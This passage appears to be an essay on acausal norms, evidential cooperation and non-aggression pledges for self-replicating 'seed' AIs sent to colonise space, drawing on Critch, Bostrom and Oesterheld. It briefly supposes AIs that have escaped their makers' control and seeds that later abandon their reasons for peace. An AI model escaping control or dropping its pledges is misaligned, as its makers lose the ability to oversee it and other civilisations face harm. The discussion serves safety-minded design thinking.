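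Andrew Critch argues in *Acausal normalcy* that distant civilizations are more likely to converge on general norms than on individual bargains. "Acausal" describes dealings between parties that cannot affect each other. People often imagine such bargains as civilizations simulating one another, with each simulation containing another. Critch thinks reasoning about what almost everyone would accept takes far less computation than this, and he says moral philosophers already do it in a rough way.

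His main candidate is respect for boundaries, such as cell membranes, fences, firewalls and national borders. Respecting a boundary means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. This is a good candidate because boundaries are physically obvious, so many different minds could notice them and guess that others had too. Such a norm would forbid a seed from entering an occupied system uninvited, but it would not cover who gets an empty one.

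One reader asked why civilizations would not instead merge all their aims into a single goal. Critch replied that they would first have to decide whom to merge with and on what terms, which already involves boundaries. The reader also worried that most of the parties might be AIs that had escaped their makers' control, whose norms would be harder to predict. Critch strongly suspects that AIs would not discover and obey such norms automatically. If he is right, makers who want a seed to respect boundaries would have to design it to do so.

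Bostrom's "good cosmic citizen" is an AI that would follow the norms of powerful beings he calls the *cosmic host*. He suggests both moral and prudential reasons to build such an AI, and thinks it may be arrogant to insist that human norms prevail. A newcomer could have prudential reasons to conform even if its choices weren't evidence of anything, because the host might be able to reward or punish it.

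*What can we say about the cosmic host* objects that the idea relies on poorly supported assumptions about what superintelligences and aliens want and whether their thinking converges. Even if norms exist, they need not require peace with weaker civilizations. Powerful civilizations might agree to leave each other alone and to remove any newcomer before it became dangerous. A seed would then have to choose between following the host's norms and keeping its pledge.

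### Keeping a pledge and trusting one

In *Invitation to comment on a draft*, Oesterheld explains that evidential cooperation does not require distant civilizations to check whether we helped them, just as a player facing a copy does not have to check what the copy did. A seed can therefore use this reasoning to decide its own conduct without anyone having to prove a pledge across interstellar distances, but it cannot use it to determine whether a particular neighbour is safe.

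Suppose a seed gives up 1 unit of value by keeping the peace and gains 10 if its neighbour leaves it alone. Suppose also that the seed's own restraint is evidence that raises the chance of a peaceful neighbour from 10% to 30%. That increase is worth 2 units on average, twice what the seed gives up, so it should keep the peace. It should also prepare its defences, because it still faces a 70% chance of a raid. Trusting the neighbour would require a high chance of peace, not just an increased one.

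The neighbour has the same difficulty, so a colony still needs the signals and inspections discussed earlier wherever its safety depends on somebody else's restraint.

### Too uncertain to rely on

In the discussion of *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, one reader suggested that acausal trade, in which distant colonies predict each other well enough to coordinate without messages, might replace the communication a galactic government would need. This could stop any colony from running a catastrophic experiment. Another reader was not sure that people could be confident enough in this to rely on it for their long-term security, and saw a good argument that other civilizations would instead systematically eliminate their rivals. The first reader answered that humanity is probably alone in the observable universe, so only its own descendants would have to cooperate.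 However, a single colony that reasoned differently could still cause the catastrophe.

Researchers on the subject are cautious too. Finnveden calls his conclusions speculative and suggests it might be good to keep early AI systems from thinking about these topics until people and AIs are more competent. He worries about rash commitments and about learning too much too soon. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published much of the early work, says in its *Overview* that evidential cooperation is not currently a research priority.

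Oesterheld prefers giving an AI a sound decision theory and letting it work out whether to cooperate to building in cooperation directly. This protects against human mistakes. For example, an AI that discovered it was alone could stop making sacrifices for civilizations that don't exist. In a seed, this flexibility is dangerous. A colony that came to believe nobody reasons as it does, or that causal decision theory is correct, would lose its evidential reason to spare a neighboring civilization. Makers who find the evidential argument for peace persuasive should therefore treat it as a reason to install a non-aggression pledge before launch, and make sure the pledge would hold even if the seed later rejected the argument.
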